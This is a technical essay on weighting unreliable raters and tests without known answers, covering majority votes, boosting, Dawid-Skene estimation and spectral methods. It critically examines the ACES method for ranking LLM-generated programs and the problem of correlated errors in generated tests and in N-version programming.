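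A condition that does not imply the weak-learner assumption must therefore either guarantee less or be combined with another assumption. The average-rater condition is combined with the assumption that raters err independently. If ten raters with 60% accuracy err independently on every item, the probability that all ten are wrong about a given item is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. In the pool of identical raters, all are wrong on four items out of ten. A majority of 101 independent raters with 60% accuracy is right 98% of the time, compared with 60% for 101 copies of one such rater.

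A majority vote among copies does no worse than the average rater, but other kinds of dependence can make it do worse. Suppose three raters are all right about two items, and on each of three other items only one rater is right, a different one each time. Each rater is right on three of the five items, but the majority is right on only two. The gap can be larger with more raters. With 101 raters, if 51 are wrong on each of 80% of the items and none are wrong on the rest, the average error rate is 40.4% and the majority's is 80%.

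That is close to the limit. A majority can be wrong only on items where at least half of the raters are wrong, and the share of such items cannot exceed twice the average error rate. Theisen and colleagues note that this bound is tight, though they regard the pools that reach it as pathological. They prove that a majority vote does no worse than the average rater if the pool is "competent", meaning that the majority is right by up to any given margin at least as often as it is wrong by up to that margin. Formally, a pool is competent if, for every t between 0 and ½, W is at least as likely to fall between t and ½ (excluding ½) as between ½ and 1 − t, where W is the share of raters that are wrong about a random item.

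Every ensemble they tested, from random forests to sets of neural networks, appeared to be competent. But competence only ensures that taking the majority does no harm. The ten identical raters are competent, since W is 0 on six items and 1 on four, yet their majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

Theisen and colleagues also restate an earlier bound that shows what the average condition is worth when nobody assumes independence. If the mean margin of a yes-or-no vote is positive, the majority's error rate is at most

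1 − (mean margin)²/(mean squared margin).

For 101 raters with 60% accuracy, the mean margin is 0.2 whether or not they are independent. If they all give the same answers, every margin is +1 or −1, the mean squared margin is 1, and the bound is a useless 96%. If they are independent, the margins cluster around 0.2, the mean squared margin is about 0.05, and the bound is 19%. The average rater is equally accurate in both pools, so the improvement comes entirely from the raters making their errors independently.

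With enough independent tests, the average condition makes the weak-learner assumption likely to hold. Under the ACES model, an incorrect program ties with or beats a correct one with probability at most exp(−mδ̄²/2). With 100 programs of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. If 500 tests have a mean δ of 0.24, the probability that any pair is tied or reversed is below 1%. If none is, equal weights on the tests order every pair correctly, which is enough for the weak-learner assumption on pairs. This result requires a mean δ more than three times the ACES threshold of 0.074. It also depends on the model's assumption that all incorrect programs have the same chance of passing each test, which excludes an incorrect program that passes every test in the pool.

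So the average-rater condition is weaker than the weak-learner assumption only if it includes neither independence nor the size of the pool. With both included, and a mean δ well above the threshold, it is the stronger condition.

### What known answers add to boosting

Boosting does not require raters to err independently, because checking their ratings against the known answers reveals the errors they share. If every rater gets an item wrong, boosting keeps increasing that item's weight until no rater does better than chance on the weighted items, which makes the failure visible.

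The weak-learner assumption is of little use without the answers. In the earlier example, one rater is perfect and nine are always wrong. The nine agree with each other on every item, and the perfect rater disagrees with all of them. A pool of nine perfect raters and one that is always wrong has exactly the same vote matrix if the good and bad items trade places. Both pools meet the weak-learner assumption, so it gives no basis for choosing whether to follow the nine or the one. Only the pool with nine perfect raters meets the average condition, so anyone who can assume that condition knows to follow the nine.

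### Why weak raters do not justify a plain majority vote

Schapire's proof relies on reweighting the items between runs, so his theorem does not imply that a simple majority vote will do well with any large collection of slightly-better-than-random raters. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, calls the belief that it does a common misconception.

Zhu compares a majority vote with a typical member of the pool. Suppose good and bad items are equally common, and let p and q be the pool's mean α and mean β. If p exceeds q, the average rater beats chance, so the pool is a collection of weak learners by the loose definition.

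As the pool grows, the share of yes votes approaches p on good items and q on bad ones. If p is above one half and q is below it, the majority's error rate falls to zero. If both are on the same side of one half, the majority eventually gives every item the same verdict and is wrong half the time.

For example, raters with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 have an average error rate of 35%, and a majority vote among many of them raises it to 50%. The majority's error rate falls to 25% if q is exactly 0.5, and to zero if q is 0.49. Zhu calls this jump a phase transition. He concludes that p > q is too weak a requirement, and that a majority vote needs p to be at least one half and q at most one half.

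This is an objection to using one half as the threshold for acceptance. With enough independent raters, a threshold of 75% would separate good items from bad ones almost perfectly in the pool with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. The objection does not apply to ACES because it only ranks programs.

Zhu's result holds even without full independence, as long as each classifier is correlated mainly with a few others, although accuracy improves more slowly as classifiers are added. With 100 classifiers, the largest possible gain over a typical member drops from about 40 percentage points to a little over 20 when the strongest correlation is 0.8. If every pair has the same positive correlation, the proof no longer applies. For a correlation of 0.7, he roughly calculates a gain of at most about 4 points, and some pools that meet his requirement on p and q gain nothing.

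The mistake is skipping the reweighting, not giving every vote the same weight. Freund and Schapire showed in 1996 that boosting can end in a simple majority vote of the hypotheses it has collected, with one vote per round. When boosting draws on a fixed pool, it can pick the same rater many times and never pick others. For example, suppose three raters each err on a different one of three items, and twenty more raters are wrong on all three. A majority vote of the first three raters is right on every item, but adding the other twenty makes the majority wrong on every item.

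Random sampling shows why such a majority exists. Under the weak-learner assumption, the raters can be weighted so that, on every item, those that are right hold at least ½ + γ of the weight. If we draw T raters independently, with repeats allowed and in proportion to those weights, each draw is right on any given item with probability at least ½ + γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority is wrong on that item is at most exp(−2γ²T), which is also AdaBoost's bound on the share of wrong items. Once T is large enough that the expected number of wrong items is less than one, some set of T draws must have a majority that is right on every item. Hsu uses such random draws to prove a bound on how well boosted votes do on new items.

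The calculation is the same as in a jury theorem, except that the independence comes from drawing raters at random. The raters in the pool may therefore share as many mistakes as the weak-learner assumption allows. But finding the weights for those draws requires items with known answers.

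## Weighting raters when correct answers are unknown

If the raters' errors are independent given an item's true status, a vote matrix contains enough information to estimate good weights without any known answers. The votes alone don't determine whether those weights favour the good items or the bad ones, but an assumption about the average rater can settle that.

### Why votes cannot say which side is right

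Suppose 30% of the programs are correct, and a test passes 80% of the correct programs and 40% of the incorrect ones. Suppose instead that 70% are correct, and the test passes 40% of the correct programs and 80% of the incorrect ones. The test passes 52% of all programs in both cases. Making the same swap for every test in the pool leaves the probability of every pattern of votes unchanged but reverses the sign of every δ.

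A method that uses only the votes must return the same ranking in both cases. The correct answers are reversed between the cases, so if the method's AUC is 0.9 in one, it is 0.1 in the other. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) makes this argument about crowdsourcing, where many low-paid workers label the same items.

Karger and colleagues therefore assume that the average worker is right more than half the time. They also suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, which makes the assumption automatically true. This definition may be reasonable for their example, deciding which images are suitable for children, but a program can pass most tests and still be incorrect.

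The swap also reverses the sign of the mean δ, so only one of the two cases can have a positive mean. Assuming that the mean is positive is therefore enough to choose between them.

### What pairs of raters reveal

Write a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The covariance of two raters' votes is the share of items on which both vote yes, minus the share expected if their votes were unrelated. Under conditional independence it equals

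παⱼαₖ + (1 − π)βⱼβₖ − [παⱼ + (1 − π)βⱼ][παₖ + (1 − π)βₖ] = π(1 − π)δⱼδₖ.

In the earlier example of two tests that each pass 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, with half the programs correct, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, which matches the 9 extra percentage points of programs that pass both tests. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proves the formula for votes written as +1 and −1, which makes every covariance four times as large.

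Three raters are enough to recover the size of each δ. Suppose half the items are good and the true values are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. With enough items, the observed covariances are

C₁₂ = 0.06, C₁₃ = −0.03, C₂₃ = −0.02.

Multiplying the two covariances that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other two raters:

δ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / [π(1 − π)C₂₃] = (0.06 × −0.03) / (0.25 × −0.02) = 0.36.

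So δ₁ is 0.6 or −0.6. The same calculation gives |δ₂| = 0.4 and |δ₃| = 0.2. Raters 1 and 2 have a positive covariance, so δ₁ and δ₂ have the same sign, and δ₃ has the opposite sign. The two solutions are therefore (0.6, 0.4, −0.2) and (−0.6, −0.4, 0.2), with means of 0.27 and −0.27. If the mean is positive, the first solution is correct.

If π is unknown and the assumed value is wrong, every estimated δ is off by the same factor, so the ranking of raters does not change. For example, if π is assumed to be 0.5 but is really 0.2, every estimated δ is 20% smaller than its true value.

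With two informative raters, the votes determine only the product of their δ values. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that three informative raters and a positive total δ are sufficient to determine each rater's δ, in a model where good and bad items are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. To find the sign of a rater's δₖ, Bonald and Combes add δₖ² to the sum of the products of δₖ with every other rater's δ. The result equals δₖ times the total δ, so it has the same sign as δₖ when the total is positive. For rater 3 above, it is 0.04 − 0.12 − 0.08 = −0.16, which correctly identifies that rater as misleading.

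Covariances estimated from real data are noisy. With 200 programs and tests that pass about half of them, the standard error of a covariance is about 0.018, so a value of −0.02 is hard to tell from zero. Dividing by a covariance that small gives a meaningless result. Bonald and Combes therefore estimate each rater's δ from the pair of other raters whose covariance is largest in absolute value.

### Dawid and Skene's alternating estimation

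The oldest widely used method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene (1979), who wanted to classify patients using the judgements of several clinicians whose error rates were unknown. Their method alternates between two steps. It estimates α and β by counting, using the current estimates of the true statuses. It then uses those values of α and β to compute the log-odds weights, which give a new estimate of the probability that each item is good.

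For yes-or-no votes, the method works like this:

1. Give each item i a starting probability qᵢ of being good, such as its share of yes votes.
2. Estimate each rater's α as its yes-rate with items weighted by qᵢ, and its β as its yes-rate with items weighted by 1 − qᵢ. Estimate π as the average qᵢ.
3. Recalculate each qᵢ. The odds that an item is good are π/(1 − π), multiplied by α/β for every yes vote and by (1 − α)/(1 − β) for every no vote.
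4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

On the small matrix of five tests and six programs, T1 passes every program, so we drop it and use the share of the other four tests that each program passes as its starting probability of being correct. This is 75% for A, C and E, 50% for B and D, and zero for F. After one round, A and C are at 87%, E at 80%, B at 53%, D at 22% and F at 6%. In the second round, the estimated δ of the misleading test T4 turns negative, as it should. But six programs are far too few for this method, and the faulty program E rises to 88% while the correct program B reaches only 58%.

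No round lowers the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes under the estimated values. But the likelihood can have several peaks, and the method may reach the wrong one. Every peak has a mirror image of the same height, with good and bad swapped, so the starting point determines which of the two the method reaches.

Starting from a plain majority verdict can fail when the raters are tests. In the earlier pool of tests that pass 95% of correct programs and 60% of incorrect ones, the majority accepts every program, so no programs are labeled incorrect and β can't be estimated. Starting from the share of tests each program passes avoids this, because correct programs begin with higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

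For decades the method had little theory behind it. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved how fast a modified version converges. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, then proved that a single round is nearly optimal, given enough raters and items and a good enough starting point. They also tested the method on five real sets of crowd labels, starting from majority vote, and it made fewer errors than majority vote on all five. In one set, of 108 bird pictures, the error rate fell from 24% to 11%.

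### Spectral methods and message passing

Parisi and colleagues use all the covariances at once. Each off-diagonal entry of the raters' covariance matrix is a constant times δⱼδₖ. Replacing the diagonal entries with values that fit the same pattern gives a matrix with a single eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, whose entries are proportional to the δ values. Using these entries as voting weights approximates the log-odds rule when the raters are only slightly better or worse than chance.

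In simulations with 100 independent classifiers and 600 unlabelled items, where δ ranged from −0.4 to 0.6, the best classifier had the largest entry in absolute value at least 80% of the time and was almost always among the top five.

An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so the method needs a rule for choosing the sign. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most classifiers beat chance, which can give a different sign from assuming that the average δ is positive. In the earlier pool of 500 tests, 100 had δ = 0.9 and 400 had δ = −0.1. The average is positive, but most of the tests are misleading, so assuming that most beat chance would give the wrong sign and reverse the ranking. Assuming a positive average fails in a pool of 300 tests with δ = 0.1 and 200 with δ = −0.3. The votes can't show which assumption is right, so choosing between them requires knowledge of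 how the tests were made.

Karger and colleagues use message passing, which alternates between scoring items and estimating raters' reliability. An item's score is the sum of its votes, counted as +1 or −1 and weighted by the current estimates of the raters' reliability. A rater's reliability is the sum of its votes, each multiplied by the score of the item voted on. Each message, an estimate passed between a rater and an item, leaves out that rater's vote on that item so that the vote doesn't reinforce itself. The reliabilities start at random values with a positive mean.

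If p is a rater's accuracy, their guarantee requires the mean of 2p − 1 over the crowd to be positive. It also requires

q²(ℓ − 1)(r − 1) > 1,

where q is the mean of (2p − 1)², each item gets ℓ votes and each rater votes on r items. With five votes per item and ten items per rater, q must exceed 1/6. Below this limit, repeating the calculation made the results worse in their experiments, and stopping after one step, which is essentially a majority vote, was better.

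Once there are enough rounds, the error bound depends on the mean square, q, and not on the mean. The mean only has to be positive, though a smaller one requires more rounds. A misleading rater can therefore be as useful as an informative one, as long as the mean across the pool stays positive.

| Method | Assumption that fixes the sign |
|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | Most raters are informative |
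| Karger and colleagues | The mean of 2p − 1 over the crowd is positive |
| Zhang and colleagues, raters equally accurate on good and bad items | Mean accuracy is above one half |
| Zhang and colleagues, general version | In each of three groups of raters, mean α is above one half and mean β below it |
| Bonald and Combes | The total δ is positive |

Zhang and colleagues make the sign rule an explicit step in their simpler algorithm. If the estimated accuracies average less than one half, the algorithm replaces every accuracy p with 1 − p. Their general version splits the raters into three groups and estimates each group's average α and β before estimating each member's. The general version's assumption is stricter than necessary for tests. Tests that pass 95% of correct programs and 60% of incorrect ones violate it because β is above one half. With only two kinds of item, it would be enough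 to call "good" whichever kind has the higher average yes-rate, which requires only a positive mean δ.

The total δ can be positive but still too small to detect. Bonald and Combes prove that, in the worst case, the number of items needed to find the sign is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square of their total δ, so halving the total quadruples the number of items. In the difficult pools, a few strong raters form two opposing groups, and only many barely informative raters are available to decide between them.

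The paper's simulation of such a pool had 50 raters and 10,000 items, with each rater voting on about a quarter of the items. Two raters had δ = 0.9, two had δ = −0.9, and the other 46 had δ values that summed to 1. Majority vote was wrong on 47% of the items. Ten rounds of alternating estimation from a spectral starting point were wrong on 40%, and the paper's own method was wrong on 19%, close to the 18% achievable with the true δ values. When the sum for the 46 weak raters rose to about 7, the square root of 50, alternating estimation and the paper's method were both wrong on about 13%. For m raters, a sum of √m is a mean of 1/√m, the same scale as in the jury theorems.

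Sign errors seem to happen on real data too. One crowdsourced dataset has 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Zhang and colleagues found that a spectral method by Dalvi and colleagues got 9% of them wrong. Bonald and Combes, who had removed workers with fewer than ten labels, found that it got 89% wrong. Reversing every answer would have cut the 89% to 11%, so the method had probably sorted most of the questions into the right two groups but swapped the groups' answers.

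### Leave-one-out AUC

In ACES, Sun and colleagues hold out one test and rank the programs by the weighted votes of the other tests. They then pair each program that passes the held-out test with each program that fails it. The leave-one-out AUC, or LOO-AUC, is the share of these pairs in which the passing program ranks higher, counting ties as half.

In the small matrix, D and E pass T4, and A, B, C and F fail it. Excluding T4 and the constant T1, A and C have three passes each, B and E have two each, D has one and F has none. Among the eight pairs of a program that passes T4 and one that fails it, the passing program has more of these remaining passes in two pairs and ties in one, so T4's LOO-AUC is 2.5/8 = 0.31. This low score correctly suggests that T4 is misleading. But T2, one of the two best tests, scores exactly 0.5, because E fails it and has more passes on the remaining tests than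 any other program.

We can derive the link to δ with one table. Let p = πα + (1 − π)β be the held-out test's pass rate, and let A be the other tests' AUC for ranking correct programs above incorrect ones. Suppose we pick one random program that passes the held-out test and one that fails it.

| Program that passes | Program that fails | Probability | Chance that the passing one ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
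| Correct | Incorrect | πα(1 − π)(1 − β) / [p(1 − p)] | A |
| Incorrect | Correct | (1 − π)βπ(1 − α) / [p(1 − p)] | 1 − A |
| Same status | Same status | The remainder | ½ |

The last column relies on conditional independence. Once a program's status is fixed, its result on the held-out test says nothing about its results on the others. Only the first two rows move the average away from one half, and they pull in opposite directions. The difference between their probabilities is π(1 − π)[α(1 − β) − β(1 − α)] / [p(1 − p)], and the bracket in the numerator simplifies to α − β. So

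expected LOO-AUC − ½ = [π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))] · (A − ½) · δ.

The first factor is always positive. LOO-AUC therefore shows the correct sign of δ when the other tests rank better than chance, and the opposite sign when they rank worse. With half the programs correct, an informative and a misleading test come out as follows:

| AUC of the other tests | LOO-AUC of a test with α = 0.8, β = 0.4 | LOO-AUC of a test with α = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
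|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

In the last row, the informative and misleading tests are mistaken for each other. This error can't be detected from the votes, so ACES uses the average condition to rule it out.

### ACES-C: weights in one step

LOO-AUC gives the sign of δ but is a poor guide to its size, because p(1 − p) differs between tests. Suppose half the programs are correct and the other tests have an AUC of 0.9. A test that passes every correct program and 90% of the incorrect ones has δ = 0.1 and an expected LOO-AUC of 0.71. The test in the table with δ = 0.4 has a lower LOO-AUC, 0.67. The lenient test looks very consistent because the few programs that fail it are all incorrect, but it doesn't distinguish most incorrect programs from correct ones.

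ACES-C, the closed-form version, corrects for this by multiplying by p(1 − p). It starts from equal weights, computes every LOO-AUC once, and sets

wⱼ = max(0, LOO-AUCⱼ − ½) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

The expected product before clipping at zero is π(1 − π)(A − ½)δⱼ. For the two tests just compared, it is 0.01 and 0.04, in proportion to their δ values of 0.1 and 0.4. A depends slightly on which test is held out, but it is nearly constant in a large pool that comfortably meets the average condition. The weights are then close to the ideal ones, which are proportional to δ for informative tests and zero for the rest.

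Sun and colleagues measure the remaining loss by R, the quantity in their Pass@k bound. For 500 tests with a mean δ of 0.15, their result guarantees at least 98% of the best possible R. The guarantee drops to 67% at a mean of 0.10 and to 21% at the formal threshold of 0.074. These figures assume that every LOO-AUC equals its expected value. With 200 programs, some will differ from it, and some tests with a δ near zero will have a LOO-AUC on the wrong side of one half.

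### ACES-O: weights by repeated improvement

ACES-O keeps recalculating the LOO-AUCs as the weights change. It looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximise

J(w) = Σⱼ wⱼ · (LOO-AUCⱼ(w) − ½).

A test contributes to J if it has a large weight and agrees with the ranking produced by the other weighted tests. AUC jumps when two programs change places, so ACES-O replaces it with a smooth approximation and improves the weights in small steps, usually 90. It first narrows the candidates to the 24 or 32 programs that pass the most tests, then starts from equal weights.

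The idea has precedents besides Dawid and Skene. *A Study of Unsupervised Adaptive Crowdsourcing* (2011) weighted users by how well their answers matched the majority's, then repeated the process. In its experiments, the weights converged quickly when the crowd was reliable and did not converge when the crowd was unreliable.

### Two constructed examples

Sun and colleagues illustrate both versions with the two invented pass matrices mentioned earlier, each with three correct programs and five incorrect ones. The easier example has eight informative tests and two misleading ones, with a mean δ of 0.16. The harder one has six informative tests and four misleading ones, with a mean δ of 0.04. Both means are below the formal threshold for ten tests.

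| Ranking | AUC, easier example | AUC, harder example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ACES-C, as published | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| ACES-C, ties counted as half | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| ACES-O, as published | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The published LOO-AUCs are too high for several tests, apparently because the calculation counted some ties as wins. Counting each tie as half a win, as the paper's definition requires, changes the result for ACES-C in both examples.

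In the easier example, majority vote already puts a correct program first, with six passes, but the third correct program ties with three incorrect ones at four passes. ACES-C gives zero weight to the two misleading tests, but also to four of the eight informative tests, two of which have a LOO-AUC of exactly 0.5. With these weights, the third correct program still ties with two incorrect ones.

The harder example contains a perfect test, t1. The ten δ values sum to 0.4, but without t1 they sum to −0.6. The other nine tests rank the programs with an AUC of 0.33. Because the programs that pass t1 are exactly the correct ones, t1's LOO-AUC is also 0.33, and ACES-C gives it no weight. Only t4, with δ = 0.47, has a LOO-AUC above one half. Ranking by t4 alone leaves two correct programs and one incorrect program tied for first, so a random pick among them is correct two-thirds of the time, compared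 with half the time under majority vote.

ACES-O recovers from this start. As its weights shift, the ranking produced by the other tests improves, and the LOO-AUC of t1 eventually reaches 1. ACES-O ends with 40% of the weight on t1 and nearly all the rest on t2 and t3, the next two most informative tests. With these weights, all three correct programs rank first.

### Is ACES the first provable criterion?

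Sun and colleagues' identity may be the first provable criterion in work on choosing programs for telling informative tests from misleading ones using only the pass matrix. They describe it as the first such criterion to their knowledge, but comparable results for vote matrices in general came several years earlier. A pass matrix is a table of yes-or-no votes, and conditional independence with a separate α and β for each test is Dawid and Skene's model. For that model, Parisi and colleagues had already shown how to recover all the δ values up to a common factor of unknown size and sign, and Zhang and colleagues had proved error bounds for a finite number of items.

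The covariance formula even gives a simpler criterion of the same kind. The covariance between one test's votes and the total number of passes on all the other tests is

π(1 − π) · δⱼ · (total δ of the other tests).

This has the same form as the ACES identity after the pass-rate correction, with the total δ of the other tests in place of A − ½. It needs no ranking, and it gives the correct sign whenever that total is positive.

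It also fails on the perfect test in the harder example, because the other tests' total is −0.6. Bonald and Combes's sign rule avoids the problem by adding back the rater's own δ², so it depends on the whole pool's total, which is 0.4. Their proof assumes raters who are equally accurate on good and bad items, but the rule's algebra uses only products of δ values and also applies to tests. With ten tests and eight programs, the estimates would be very noisy.

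Sun and colleagues cite Dawid and Skene and liken each test to a noisy annotator, but they do not compare ACES with alternating estimation or a spectral method. So it is unclear how much of their improvement over majority vote is specific to LOO-AUC.

### Does ACES-O avoid the average condition?

The paper's second claim is that ACES-O does not require the average-quality assumption, but the swap argument shows that it must require some other assumption instead. If the five programs labelled incorrect in the easier example are actually correct, and the other three are incorrect, the pass matrix stays the same. ACES-O therefore returns the same weights and ranking, but its AUC is 0 instead of 1, and the mean δ is −0.16 instead of 0.16.

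The objective J can't be used to distinguish the two cases either. In expectation, each test contributes its weight times a positive factor times (A − ½)δ. The swap reverses the signs of both A − ½ and δ, so their product stays the same. J is higher when tests agree with each other, which misleading tests can also do.

J can be higher for weights that rank the programs wrongly than for weights that rank them correctly. In the easier example, the two misleading tests, t9 and t10, have identical columns because both pass all five incorrect programs and fail all three correct ones. Putting half the weight on each test ranks every incorrect program above every correct one, yet both tests have a LOO-AUC of 1 and J reaches its maximum of 0.5. The published ACES-O weights rank the programs perfectly but give a J of only about 0.32.

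ACES-O succeeds here because it starts from equal weights and moves to a nearby local maximum instead of searching for the global one. Weighting the tests equally amounts to a majority vote, as does the preliminary cut to the programs that pass the most tests. The method depends on the assumption about the average test because it starts from equal weights. Sun and colleagues use this assumption to explain why equal weights are a good starting point.

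ACES-O does not need the formal threshold, and it can still work when some informative tests look misleading at the start. It can also pick a correct program on a particular problem where the mean δ is negative, and Sun and colleagues report such cases. But for every pass matrix on which it ranks well with a negative mean, there is a possible set of true statuses with a positive mean under which the same ranking is equally bad.

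### Other ways to settle the sign

A few known answers can replace the assumption about the average rater. Suppose a method has divided the programs into two groups that match their true statuses 95% of the time, but doesn't show which group holds the correct programs. Checking one random program identifies that group with 95% probability, and the majority of three checks does so with more than 99%. A program known to be incorrect is as useful as one known to be correct, and one input that a program handles wrongly is enough to prove it incorrect. The known program should be a typical candidate, because a blank program that fails every test is little help in identifying which group contains the plausible but faulty ones.

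Knowing π also helps if it is not one half, because the swap changes π to 1 − π. But covariances don't reveal the difference, since π(1 − π) is the same for both. The information is in the votes of three raters at a time. Subtract each rater's average vote from its vote on an item, multiply the three results, and average over the items. The expected value is

π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)δ₁δ₂δ₃.

If we know that 20% of the programs are correct, the sign of this number gives the sign of δ₁δ₂δ₃, which is enough to choose between the two solutions. The signal is weak, though. It is only −0.0046 for the three raters with δ values of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. If each rater passes about half the programs, the standard error with 200 programs is about 0.009, and we would need about 3,000 programs for the signal to be twice its standard error. A larger pool of raters provides many more triples to average.

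*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) estimates π in this way from a small labelled sample. Its system, Weaver, combines model judges and other automatic scorers to choose among a language model's answers. The labelled sample covers 1% of the questions, often only five to ten. Weaver then finds each judge's error rates from equations that match the observed votes of single judges and of pairs.

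Even with π known, these equations usually have two solutions, the second with the sign of every δ reversed. The reversed solution is impossible if it would give a strong judge a probability below 0 or above 1. For example, if π is 0.2 and a judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, the reversed solution would have that judge accept −6% of the good ones. In a pool of weaker judges, something else has to rule out the reversed solution. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that the guarantees for methods of this kind depend on a baseline level of quality, and Weaver discards low-quality judges before estimation.

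## Detecting raters that make the same mistakes

When raters share errors, their majority can be less accurate than any one of them, as in the earlier example of three raters and five items:

| Item | R1 | R2 | R3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
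| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Every rater is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. The majority of three independent raters with the same accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time.

### How many independent votes a pool is worth

A common summary of shared error is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent raters whose average vote would vary as much as the pool's does. Take items of one status, say the incorrect programs, and suppose that each vote has variance σ² and each pair of raters has correlation ρ. The total of m votes contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average vote:

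σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.

For k independent raters it would be σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, 500 votes carry about as much information as 10 independent ones (500/50.9 = 9.8). Adding more raters hardly helps, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ. Equal correlation between all pairs is a simplification, but Zhu considers it more realistic than independence for classifiers produced by the same random procedure.

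A correlation of 0.1 between tests would make the guarantees that come with the average condition much harder to obtain, because 500 tests would be worth only 9.8 independent votes. The mean δ that the ACES condition requires would rise from 0.074 to 0.53. With 100 incorrect programs, the mean δ needed for a positive bound on Pass@1 would rise from 0.136 to about 0.97, which only a nearly perfect set of tests could reach.

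Replacing m with k in those formulas gives only a rough guide, because Hoeffding's inequality requires full independence. Chebyshev's inequality requires only the variance, so its bound still holds with k in place of m. For 500 equally accurate raters who are right 80% of the time, the bound on the majority's error rate is 0.4% if the raters are independent and 18% if their errors have a correlation of 0.1.

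Even exact pairwise correlations don't determine how often a majority is right. In the table above, each pair of raters has an error correlation of 1/6, so the formula counts the three raters as 2.25 votes, but their majority is right less often than any one of them. If instead all three are wrong about item 1, a different one is wrong about each of items 2, 3 and 4, and none is wrong about item 5, every accuracy and pairwise correlation stays the same, but the majority is right 80% of the time.

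### Why generated tests are likely to share errors

Tests become dependent when some incorrect programs are harder to catch than others. Suppose 98% of the incorrect programs pass each test with probability 20%, and the other 2% share a bug that no test triggers, so they pass every test. The test results are independent for any particular program, but across all the incorrect programs they have a correlation of 0.07, so 500 tests are equivalent to about 13 independent votes.

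Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, applied the effective number of votes to tests with random inputs. A known-correct solution supplied the expected outputs, so no test was wrong. As they added tests, the share of faulty programs caught by at least one test still levelled off below 100%. They approximated the ceiling as 1 − (1 − p̄)^(1/ρ), where p̄ is the average probability that a single test catches a faulty program. If p̄ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, the ceiling is 89%.

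A misread specification causes a worse kind of dependence. Suppose a task asks for the distinct elements of a list in their original order, but a model takes this to mean sorted order. It may then write programs that sort the list and tests that require sorted output, so the wrong programs pass. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), two graduate students classified a sample of invalid generated tests by cause. The most common cause, at 28%, was expecting behaviour the specification doesn't request. Ma and colleagues also found that models' programs passed the models' own tests much more easily than a contest's official ones.

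Tests can also repeat errors from code that the model has already seen. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written, kept the one that was hardest to catch for each task, and asked the models to write tests. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code did not close the gap. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, models that saw buggy code wrote on average 138 tests that accepted the bug and 104 that exposed it.

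Writing the tests first prevents the code from influencing them. It does not prevent a model from misreading the same description twice.

### Separate authors, shared faults

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions' outputs are decided by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

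The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. One version failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the other university failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

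About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification. They cautioned that their result concerned one small program, and that N-version programming might still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the programs failed independently.

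Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents wrote 69 versions from the same specification, 23 in each of three languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed with the number that independence predicts:

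| Versions | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures coincided far more often than expected by chance. The nearly equal counts for the three languages suggest that mostly the same inputs were difficult in all of them.

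Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how varying difficulty produces such coincidences even when programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

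Independence predicts only the first term. The failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally difficult.

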